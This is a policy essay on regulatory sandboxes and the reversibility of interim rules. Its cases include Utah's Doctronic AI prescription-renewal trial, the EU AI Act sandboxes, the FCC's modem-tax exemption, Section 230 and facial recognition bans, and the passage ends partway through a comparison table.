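When Congress decides in 2027 whether to let the spaceflight ban end, it will have only a little more evidence about safety than when it last extended the ban. An end date forces a decision without producing the evidence needed to make it. Regulators set up sandboxes, or supervised trials, to gather that evidence. In the worked example, a small trial was worth almost as much as permission with perfect reversal, but only because the trial usually revealed the truth. Real sandboxes vary widely in how much they reveal.

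### How a sandbox works

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, and many later ones copy its steps.

A firm applying to the sandbox has to show that its product is new and could benefit consumers, and that the firm is ready to test it and needs the sandbox to do so. The FCA received 146 applications in its first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to test.

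The regulator then decides which rules to relax. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules, but not an act of Parliament. It can also tell a firm how it interprets a rule, or promise not to take enforcement action over the test. Many start-ups mainly needed a licence, and the FCA gave them a restricted one that covered only the trial.

Sandboxes also limit the scale of a test, for example by capping the number of customers and ending the test after about six months. These limits reduce the damage a bad product can do, but they also reduce what anyone can learn. If a product seriously harms one customer in 500, a test with 200 customers would show no harm about two times in three. With 1,500 customers, that would happen about one time in 20.

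During the test, the firm reports to the regulator on measures the two agreed on beforehand. These measures show little without a comparison. For example, if 3% of borrowers in a trial miss a payment, the regulator needs to know how many similar borrowers miss payments on ordinary loans.

At the end of the trial, the firm submits a final report and either applies for full permission or stops. This is simple for a firm that only needed a licence. But if the firm needed a waiver, its product becomes illegal again when the waiver expires, even after a successful trial, unless someone extends the waiver or changes the general rule. The agency running the trial often can't change the rule, because a legislature wrote it. A sandbox therefore works best if its designers settle in advance who will decide about the general rule, when, and on what evidence.

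### Waiving rules or advising on them

Some regulatory sandboxes suspend rules, but those under the EU's AI Act mostly just help firms follow them. A company agrees on a plan with a national authority, develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time before selling it, and gets advice on what the Act requires. The requirements still apply, but the authority cannot fine the company for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any harm it causes to other people. At the end, it receives a report that officials must take into account in its favour when they later check its product.

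The Act does relax one rule substantially. Under strict conditions, a company in a sandbox may reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop a system that serves an important public interest, such as health.

An advisory sandbox can show that a rule is unclear or expensive to follow, but it is a poor way to find out whether the rule is necessary, because everyone in the trial still has to follow it. A sandbox that waives the rule can test this, but its customers lose a protection during the trial. The choice should depend on what the regulator doesn't know. If employers are confused about how to document a hiring tool, advice is enough. If a state wants to know whether a doctor has to approve every prescription renewal, it needs a trial in which some renewals are made without a doctor's approval.

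Every EU member state was supposed to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries, by 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk duties also moved this deadline to 2 August 2027. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin four months later, so a company that enters a new sandbox on that deadline will have little time to act on the advice it gets there.

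Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in April 2025. In December its AI agency published 16 practical guides based on the pilot. Firms that never applied can use the guides too, which is probably the best argument for advisory sandboxes, since the advice would otherwise help only the few firms that get in.

### The evidence from finance

The strongest study of any sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche, examines whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA picks promising firms, so simply comparing participants with other start-ups would be misleading. But it admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare those that had already entered with those admitted later. They also compared participants with similar firms that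 never took part.

Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, so a firm with a 10% chance of finding investors in a given period would have a 15% chance after entering. Participants were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. The funding gains were larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. The FCA's vetting seems to have reassured investors, and the sandbox also reduced uncertainty about regulation.

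These results show that sandboxes help the firms inside them, but not that those firms' customers benefited. Total investment may not have risen either, because investors may have moved money away from equally good firms outside the sandboxes.

Attempts to run trials across borders have gone less well. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. It received 38 applications, which led to two live tests. A firm had to satisfy every regulator involved, and each had its own criteria and law. AI companies that sell in many countries would face the same problem.

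An American trial of AI lending did measure results for customers. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, told Upstart that it did not intend to take action over the lender's use of unusual data, such as education, to assess borrowers. In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a traditional one. In 2019 Upstart reported that its model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model and charged 16% lower interest on average. In 2020 an outside group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, submitted test applications that were identical except for the university. It found that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Both findings could be true, because an average can improve while some groups do worse.

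The arrangement ended in 2022, when Upstart asked to leave so that it could change its model without waiting for the agency's review. A company that updates its software every few weeks may find even cooperative supervision too slow, and regulators can learn little about a new version from a trial of the previous one.

### Hilary Allen's objections

Hilary Allen, an American law professor who has long studied financial sandboxes, argued in 2025 that governments should not copy them for AI. She objects that researchers have mostly measured benefits to firms, such as funding. Supporters can reply that better-funded newcomers may offer the public lower prices or new services. That is plausible but remains a guess until someone measures it, and the Upstart trial shows that an agency can require such measurement.

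She also argues that the firms in a sandbox are unrepresentative. They volunteered for supervision and know officials are watching, so they probably behave better than the firms that would enter the market if the rule changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to repeal a rule because a trial went well. It matters less if the regulator makes the conditions of the trial the new rule. For example, if a product was safe when doctors checked a tenth of its decisions, the new rule can require every seller to have doctors check a tenth.

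Another objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Officials who choose a firm and announce its trial at a press conference will find it embarrassing to shut the trial down. Outside evaluators and stopping conditions published before the trial reduce this risk, but neither protects customers if the same officials can rewrite the conditions during the trial.

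Finally, sandboxes cost money that agencies could spend on ordinary supervision. In a survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, regulators' sandbox costs ranged from about $25,000 to more than $1 million. An office that answers firms' questions is cheaper and reaches more firms. A sandbox is worth the extra cost mainly when the regulator needs evidence that only a trial can produce.

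### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's sandbox. Its most controversial trial is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for $4 each. Normally only a licensed professional may renew a prescription.

The case for the trial rests on access to care. Doctors are scarce in much of Utah, and patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking their medicine. The office cites an estimate that such lapses contribute to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, though nobody knows how many of those easier renewals would prevent.

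The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, describes a trial of a system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs such as opioids. The trial began with a list of 191 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

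The contract relies on enforcement discretion and does not change any law. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which is also a party, promises not to act against Doctronic for doing a licensed professional's work, as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they played no direct part in. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue. Either the office or the company can end the trial at any time for any reason, so the state could stop a harmful trial quickly.

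Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic reports to the office monthly and must pass on complaints and any harm it learns of.

#### What the figures show

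Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the phase one results that the state published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor thought renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who agreed with the referral in 69% of them and considered the AI too cautious in 31%.

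| Out of 100 requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this too cautious | 9 |

The office told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*. In the data sheet, quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the office wrote that it would like to reduce the unnecessary referrals eventually, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen".

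The agreement figures are encouraging but weaker than they look. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The 97% figure is also lenient. A second doctor looked only at disagreements, so nobody rechecked a renewal that the first doctor wrongly approved. Most importantly, the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice a missing fact, such as a recent decline in kidney function that the patient didn't know about.

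The number of cases is also small. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that journalists obtained from the state (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). That share is far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the state's figures. The two figures may count different things, because a patient can give up or fail the identity check before the AI recommends anything.

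The company says that the trial has caused no harm. Even if that is true, 600 renewals without a serious injury would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1 in 200. If doctors approved those renewals first, the results reflect the doctors' decisions as well as the AI's. Phase two would be a better test, since patients would receive the medicine before a doctor reviewed the renewal. But 1,000 renewals without a serious injury would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 330, and at that rate a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would seriously injure about 300 people. The trial can therefore show that the AI makes sensible decisions in ordinary cases, and catch a common problem, but it cannot rule out a rare and serious one.

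#### The medical board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, made up of doctors and other medical professionals, advises the state on licensing. Its chairman told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the trial from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote to ask that the trial be suspended immediately. They objected that nobody had consulted the board beforehand, and argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because doctors use renewals to adjust doses and look for side effects. Without this check, they argued, patients might stay on unsuitable medicines for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

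The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. The officials invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, and said members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

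The state's main argument held only for phase one. The board was worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving renewals in advance, and the promised safety benchmarks address that worry only if people can see them. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach before moving to the next phase. The company and the office could therefore treat the same results as either a pass or a fail.

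The office tightened the rules soon afterwards. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, it considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record. It acknowledged that the record matters most for long-term illness, which the trial covers. But 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor, and a strict requirement might exclude the people who need the service most. Pharmacists and telehealth companies also renew prescriptions without full records. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and that it document why some refuse.

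It is hard to accept the office's argument that the trial's list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. The same memorandum proposed removing a heart medicine, flecainide, from the list and requiring recent laboratory results for four other drugs on it, three that prevent blood clots and one for high blood pressure. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug.

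The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped many claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The contract had preserved patients' right to sue, but the company's terms could have discouraged them from doing so. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It had approved the trial without fixing these terms, and patients had been using the service for four months.

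The objections improved the trial, which suggests Utah should have consulted the board before launch. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and the office has commissioned an independent check of Doctronic's data.

#### Extension or legislation

The contract runs for 12 months from the last signature, on 24 October 2025, so the trial ended in October 2026 unless the state extended it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described it as still running on 1 December, so the state has probably granted an extension or is counting from the launch, which it announced on 6 January 2026. Doctronic may ask for only one extension, of up to 12 months. The statute that created the office expires on 1 July 2027, before a full extension would end, unless the legislature renews it.

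Meanwhile, the state is expanding the programme. In October it signed agreements with the University of Utah's health system, the large hospital group Intermountain Health and others, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The new trials include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators taking part (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Three of the trials could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The state had about 40 more proposals to consider. It approved the new trials before Doctronic's had produced good evidence of benefit. The office's spring status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, noted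 that most measurements of benefit would come in later phases. Seven months after launch, the trial was still in phase one.

On 24 November the office published draft legislation for 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would allow AI to act without a clinician's meaningful review only under a sandbox agreement. "Meaningful review" would require a clinician to evaluate each decision for the particular patient before it takes effect. Reviewing a sample of decisions, or reviewing them after they reach the patient, would not count, and those are the checks planned for phases two and three of the Doctronic trial. If the draft became law, Doctronic could leave the sandbox only by having doctors approve every renewal, which would remove most of the savings it set out to test.

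The draft writes a restrictive default into law and makes the sandbox the only way around it. That is a cautious response to thin evidence, but sandbox trials are temporary. Doctronic's lasts one year, and the office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that relief can last from one to three years, so later agreements may be longer. The legislature will eventually have to decide what a successful trial entitles a company to do. The slides for the medical board list possibilities such as licensing AI systems somewhat like doctors after a supervised "digital residency", or letting them work under an individual doctor's oversight.

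The draft appears to use one lesson from the trial. Sandbox agreements could not waive liability for malpractice, and whoever controls an AI that acts before a clinician's review would be liable as a health care provider. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any responsible company. The office described the text as "not set in stone", and the bill has no number yet.

### Texas and the federal bill

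Texas opened its sandbox on 1 January 2026 under a broader AI law. A company can test a system for up to 36 months, or longer if it has a good reason. During that time, the attorney general may not take action against it for breaking a rule the state has waived. Applicants must describe the system's benefits and risks and show that they comply with federal law. Companies in the sandbox then report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The state cannot waive the law's own bans, such as the one on developing AI intended to encourage suicide.

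Utah and Texas can relax only their own rules. Perrone notes that federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, so a federal agency might object to a trial that a state has approved.

Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let a company ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal regulation for its AI product. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, and if it refused, the company could appeal to the science office. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to a total of ten. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the new Congress convenes.

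A ten-year waiver is hard to describe as a trial. By the calculation applied earlier to freezes on state laws, it would be worth about 40% of a permanent exemption to a patient company and almost 90% to one that cares mainly about the next few years. The company would then have little reason to ask for a change in the general rule, which its competitors would still have to follow. The appeal also lets officials with no expertise in, say, aircraft or medicines overrule the agency that has it. But a two-year limit without renewal might be too short for a medical product whose benefits appear slowly. A better compromise would make each renewal depend on new published evidence.

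| Sandbox | What a firm gets | How long it lasts | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | Restricted licence, advice, sometimes a waiver | Usually about six months | Acts of Parliament |
| EU AI Act | Advice, supervised tests, protection from fines | Set in each plan | The Act's requirements and liability for harm |
| Utah (Doctronic's contract) | State promises not to enforce named rules | 12 months, plus up to 12 more | Federal law and patients' right to sue |
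| Texas | State promises not to enforce waived rules | Up to 36 months, or longer for good reason | Federal law and Texas's bans on some AI systems |
| SANDBOX Act (not passed) | Waiver of federal regulations | Two years at a time, up to ten | Federal statutes |

### How often a sandbox changes the general rule

The World Bank counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries in 2020, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many led to a rule change. Regulators usually publish how many firms they admitted, a number they control, but seldom what they did with the results. Even a count of rule changes would be hard to interpret, because a regulator may have planned the change before the trial began.

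Some sandboxes have had successes. Malaysia's central bank used its sandbox to let a money-transfer company check customers' identities online, and later issued rules allowing financial firms generally to do the same. Spain's guides are a smaller success because they explain a rule without changing it.

Utah also passed a law on mental health chatbots in March 2025, after its AI office had studied the subject and signed an agreement with a chatbot company. The law requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data. But it passed too early for legislators to have learned much from the company's trial. The office's conversations with therapists, companies and patients probably mattered more, and the office could have held them without a sandbox.

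Other sandboxes continue without settling what the general rule should be. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court began a two-year trial that let companies owned by non-lawyers offer legal services. It later extended the trial to seven years, until 2027. A long trial may be justified if the evidence comes in slowly, but meanwhile the participants operate under terms that their competitors don't have.

States are opening sandboxes for medical AI while federal regulation stalls, according to *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026). Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's main obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. Small state trials that each measure different things may not supply that proof. Doctronic's 1,250 closely reviewed patients are too few to detect rare harm, but ten states that used the same safety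 measures could pool 12,500. If none of those patients suffered a serious injury, the upper limit on the rate would fall to about 1 in 4,200.

A legislature can also make it harder for officials to ignore a trial's results. It could require the regulator to publish, within, say, six months of the final report, either a proposed new rule or its reasons for keeping the old one. Waivers would end on the same date. The firms in the trial would then have a reason to produce convincing evidence quickly, because they would lose the most if the regulator found it inadequate.

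## Judging whether an interim rule can be undone

A successful trial does little good if nobody can change the general rule afterwards. In the worked example, the best first rule depended heavily on r, the chance that a regulator stops a harmful use, and s, the chance that it lifts a needless ban. Nobody can look up r and s for a new technology, but the history of older rules helps to estimate them.

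### Law, behaviour and effects

Undoing a rule can mean changing the law, getting people to change their behaviour or reversing the effects, and one of these can be easy when another is impossible. For example, a city council can vote at a single meeting to ban police from using facial recognition, but officers may get around the ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that some officers in San Francisco and Austin had done so by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A ban also cannot undo the 30 hours Robert Williams spent in custody after Detroit police arrested him over a false match in 2020.

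An estimate of r has to combine the chance that officials would change the law with the chance that companies and users would then comply. If these chances are 50% and 60%, r is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the worked example, permission is then worth −4 + 9 × 0.3 = −1.3, so even a ban that yields no information is better.

Lasting effects reduce the value of stopping a harmful use. If a fraction e of the harm continues after the use ends, permission is worth −4 + 9r × (1 − e). With r = 0.8, its value falls from 3.2 to −0.4 if half of the harm continues. Delay also raises e, so if the regulator needs half of the second period to stop the use, e is 0.5 even if the harm then ends completely.

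How easily an interim rule can be undone depends heavily on the AI product. A developer can quickly switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did in Italy, but it cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

A ban can have lasting effects too. Companies and researchers may not return when it ends, so lifting it may restore only part of the work it stopped.

### How a rule becomes hard to change

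Entrenchment is the process by which an interim rule becomes hard to change. The political scientist Paul Pierson explained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that it happens when each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next one is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red ball raises the chance only from 1/2 to 51/101, or about 50.5%. Early chance events therefore matter much more than later ones.

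Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence because people have to act together to change anything, existing institutions constrain them, those in office can use their power to gain more, and the results of a policy are hard to see. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) suggests that all four features fit Congress.

The simplest cause of entrenchment is that people invest on the assumption that a rule will last. Suppose that ending a permissive rule would benefit the public by 40 units, and that each year companies invest 10 units in ways that would be worthless without the rule. Ending it after three years would still leave society better off by 10. Ending it after five years would leave society worse off by 10, although the rule is no better than it was at the start. An official may then be right to keep the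 rule. But companies that expect officials to reason this way will invest heavily even under a rule described as temporary.

A rule also affects who has the money and organisation to defend it. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue that politicians can make a policy last without changing any voting rules, by choosing policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. An interim rule can do this by accident. Companies that profit from a permissive rule grow, hire lobbyists and form trade associations. Companies that would have done better under a strict rule, such as makers of a safer but slower product, may never start, so they cannot lobby. A ban can similarly strengthen whoever sells the older product.

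An interim rule is also harder to undo when more bodies must agree to the change. A city council can often reverse itself with one vote, but a bill in Congress can fail at several points, and attempts to fast-track it are even easier to block. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These hurdles protect the existing rule, whether it is strict or lax.

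Courts entrench rules by following earlier decisions. Oona Hathaway, a law professor, argued in 2001 that the order in which cases happen to reach the courts can determine which rule a legal system ends up following. The first ruling on a new question may come from a case with unusual facts or weak arguments, but later judges cite it, lawyers base their advice on it and companies plan around it. *The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent can make judges less likely to notice that conditions have changed, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the decision.

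The US Supreme Court gives precedents especially strong weight when they interpret a statute, reasoning that Congress can correct a mistaken reading. Hasen's count of overrides suggests that Congress now seldom does. Bell writes in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that a rule is harder to change when it is "embedded", meaning that many other parts of the law depend on it.

Finally, an agency that leaves an activity alone may never learn how to regulate it. It receives no applications or accident reports, so it has little reason to hire specialists. When a problem appears, companies can truthfully say that the agency lacks the expertise to write good rules. This happened to some extent with medical software at the FDA. An approval requirement, by contrast, creates an experienced staff with an interest in keeping it.

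### A temporary exemption for data services

In 1983 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) introduced access charges, which long-distance phone companies pay local ones for each minute of a call. Companies that sold data services over phone lines, such as email and databases, also used the local network to reach customers in other states, but they had been paying the much lower rates of ordinary businesses. The FCC temporarily exempted them because, it explained in *MTS and WATS Market Structure* (1983), the new charges could have raised some users' costs as much as tenfold.

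In June 1987 the FCC proposed to end the exemption. It reasoned that data companies had had time to adjust, and that other phone users were paying more than their share of the local network's costs. It received formal comments from 129 parties. Most local phone companies, several state regulators and some consumer groups supported the proposal. Data companies, their customers, and computer makers such as Apple and IBM opposed it. The public also sent thousands of letters against what people called a "modem tax", according to Tedium (2023).

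Several phone companies argued that data companies had known since 1983 that the charges were coming, but some data companies replied that they had not had enough notice.

The FCC kept the exemption in 1988 because the industry was changing unusually fast, according to *Amendments of Part 69* (1988). New rules on network access were about to take effect, and a court had just let the regional phone companies offer some data services. The agency said it could revisit the issue "at some appropriate future date". It kept the exemption again in 1997, partly to avoid disrupting a "still-evolving" industry, according to its *Implementation of the Local Competition Provisions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1999). The uncertainty that had been a reason to make the exemption temporary became a reason to keep it. An agency that waits for a fast-growing industry to settle down before ending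 an interim rule may wait for decades.

A majority of the FCC's commissioners could have ended the exemption without Congress, so the number of bodies that had to agree explains very little of its entrenchment. The commissioners did end a similar exemption, which began in the same set of rules, for companies that resold long-distance phone service. Data companies probably had more allies than the resellers did. Those who commented in 1987 included American Airlines, the American Library Association and Boeing's computer company, and few of their opponents wanted the charges to start immediately. An FCC spokeswoman quoted in Tedium explained, "There wasn't enough support from the phone companies."

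Companies then built the consumer internet on the exemption. Internet providers paid a flat monthly fee for phone lines that could receive unlimited calls, so they could offer customers unlimited use for a flat price. By the early 2000s there were about 7,000 providers, and the exemption was saving them an estimated $5 billion to $7 billion a year, according to Next TV's *Dial-Up 'Subsidy'*. One of their trade associations had 1,600 members. Ending the exemption would have raised costs for millions of households. In 1999 the FCC published a fact sheet, *No Consumer Per-Minute Charges to Access ISPs*, denying rumours that it planned to do so.

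Other rules came to depend on the exemption. Because of it, the FCC treated calls to internet providers as local calls for some purposes. When an older local phone company passed such a call to a newer one, the newer company argued that the older one therefore owed it the fee for completing a local call. State regulators and the FCC had to deal with the resulting disputes.

The exemption was probably good for internet users. In Britain, where people paid by the minute to go online, internet use was significantly lower in the late 1990s. But the exemption also had drawbacks. The National Regulatory Research Institute (1998), which advised state regulators, compared it to the tax break for home mortgages and argued that it influenced which companies would succeed. The institute also thought it encouraged people to keep using slow phone connections. The FCC's arguments for keeping the exemption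 in 1988 were mainly about disruption and timing, so a bad exemption could have survived for the same reasons.

The exemption lost most of its importance without any decision to end it, because households moved to broadband. AOL closed its dial-up service in 2025. The FCC also proposed, in *Reforming Legacy Rules for an All-IP Future* (2026), to phase out the remaining charges between phone companies, which would leave few charges for the exemption to cover.

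### Section 230

Courts can extend and later narrow a permissive rule without any change to its text, as the history of Section 230 shows, although Congress did not intend that law to be temporary. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. This gave websites a reason not to moderate. In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provides.

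Under older law, a bookshop could be liable for a defamatory book if it knew what the book contained. Section 230, enacted in 1996, did not say clearly whether websites still had this liability. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that they did not. An anonymous user had posted adverts for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran received many threats and complained to AOL, which was slow to act. The court protected AOL even though the company knew about the posts, partly because liability would give websites a reason to delete anything that drew a complaint.

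Other federal courts followed this reading. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned it in 2020, but by then companies with billions of users relied on it, and the Supreme Court had never ruled on the point.

Congress has substantially cut back Section 230's protection for websites only once, in 2018, 22 years after passing it. The 2018 law lets victims of sex trafficking sue websites in some circumstances and lets states prosecute the sites. This cut was easier than most because the victims were sympathetic, a Senate investigation had exposed the classified-ad site Backpage, and Facebook supported the final bill. The Senate passed it by 97 votes to 2.

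Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote on the law because it did not want to risk its other services. But prosecutors had brought only one case under the new federal crime by 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office. The law quickly led platforms to remove some legal content, but it is much less clear how far it reduced trafficking.

Repealing Section 230 has support from both parties. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and eight others introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) in December 2025. It would repeal the section two years after enactment so that people harmed online could sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*. The two-year delay would work somewhat like a statutory hammer, because technology companies would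 need a replacement law and are well placed to lobby for one. If the current Congress does not pass the bill, senators will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court*, 2026). The following week, Senator Durbin again called for its repeal after juries in New Mexico and California had found social media companies liable (MLex, *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230*, 2026). The Medill News Service reported that Senator Josh Hawley, when asked how supporters would get past the technology lobby, pointed to a narrower bill on child abuse material that the Judiciary Committee had passed unanimously.

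Repealing Section 230 would not bring back the internet of 1995. Experts told The Washington Times (2026) that platforms might either remove far more content or stop moderating it. Small forums would probably find the resulting lawsuits hardest to afford, so repeal could also strengthen the largest companies.

Meanwhile, courts themselves have narrowed Section 230's protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so the section did not cover them. On 10 August 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled that the section is a defence against liability but does not protect companies from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230* argues that the ruling removes the section's main benefit, which was ending bad cases before they became expensive. Techdirt has long defended the section, but it is right that the cost of a lawsuit matters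 even to a company that would win. Courts can therefore weaken a precedent gradually, though here it took almost 30 years.

#### Does Section 230 cover AI output?

Section 230 protects a company only for information that comes from someone else, not for information it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating. A developer seems at least partly responsible for the sentences its chatbot produces. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's two main sponsors in 1996, have said that it does not cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing.

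The opposing argument is that a chatbot responds to a user's request with material derived from other people's writing. Courts have protected search engines that show short extracts from websites, and a chatbot that summarises a page does something similar. The argument is fairly strong when the chatbot closely summarises a source, and weak when it makes a false accusation that appears in no source.

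Companies have sometimes avoided testing whether Section 230 protects what their chatbots say. When a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company's motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment instead. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so an early appeals court ruling could have as much influence as *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 decision whose broad reading of Section 230 other courts followed.

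Whether the section covers AI output would also change r. If it does not, general law applies, and courts can adjust it case by case. If it does, a company could avoid liability even for harm that everyone has recognised, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to change this. In 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from the section. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a full vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it.

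### Facial recognition bans that gave way

Some restrictions on AI have ended much faster. Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition from 1 July 2021, after news that detectives in Norfolk had tried the Clearview AI search engine without telling city leaders. The ban was to last until a statute authorised the technology. The legislature passed one in 2022, and the ban ended after exactly a year.

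Virginia's new law replaced the ban with a more detailed rule instead of going back to the rules that applied before it. Police may use only software that has scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests, they may not track people live, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest warrant.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. As killings rose, the mayor and police asked for an exception, and in July 2022 the city council let police use it to investigate violent crime. Politico reported in 2023 that police had carried out 15 searches in roughly the first year, leading to one arrest. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had also been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules did not allow.

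California instead gave its restriction an end date. For three years from January 2020, it barred police from using facial recognition on body-camera footage. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in 2022, and the ban lapsed.

Almost none of the causes of entrenchment applied to these bans. No company had invested much on the assumption that the bans would last. The people the bans protected mostly did not know that police might misidentify them, while police forces were organised and already knew how to use the software. A single council or legislature could change the rule, and no court had built a doctrine on it. Elhauge's theory would also predict the result in Virginia, since the ban burdened a group that was very good at getting the legislature to act.

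But San Francisco and Boston kept similar bans, adopted in 2019 and 2020 respectively, when Virginia and New Orleans changed course. Local politics therefore mattered as well. A rule that is not entrenched can be reversed, but it won't necessarily be.

Quick reversals can also be mistakes. Virginia and New Orleans seem to have changed their rules more because of rising crime than because of evidence about the technology. In the worked example, a ban from which others learn the facts is worth 7s − 9u, where u is the chance that a needed ban ends. A regulator that lifts 90% of its bans regardless of the evidence has s = 0.9 and u = 0.9, so the ban is worth 6.3 − 8.1 = −1.8. Estimating s usefully therefore requires judging whether the rule would change because it was wrong or merely because it was unpopular.

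### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main interim rules and delays discussed by December 2026, including some rules that nobody intended to be temporary.

| Rule | Intended to last | Actually lasted | Extensions | Who gained from it | Who could change it |
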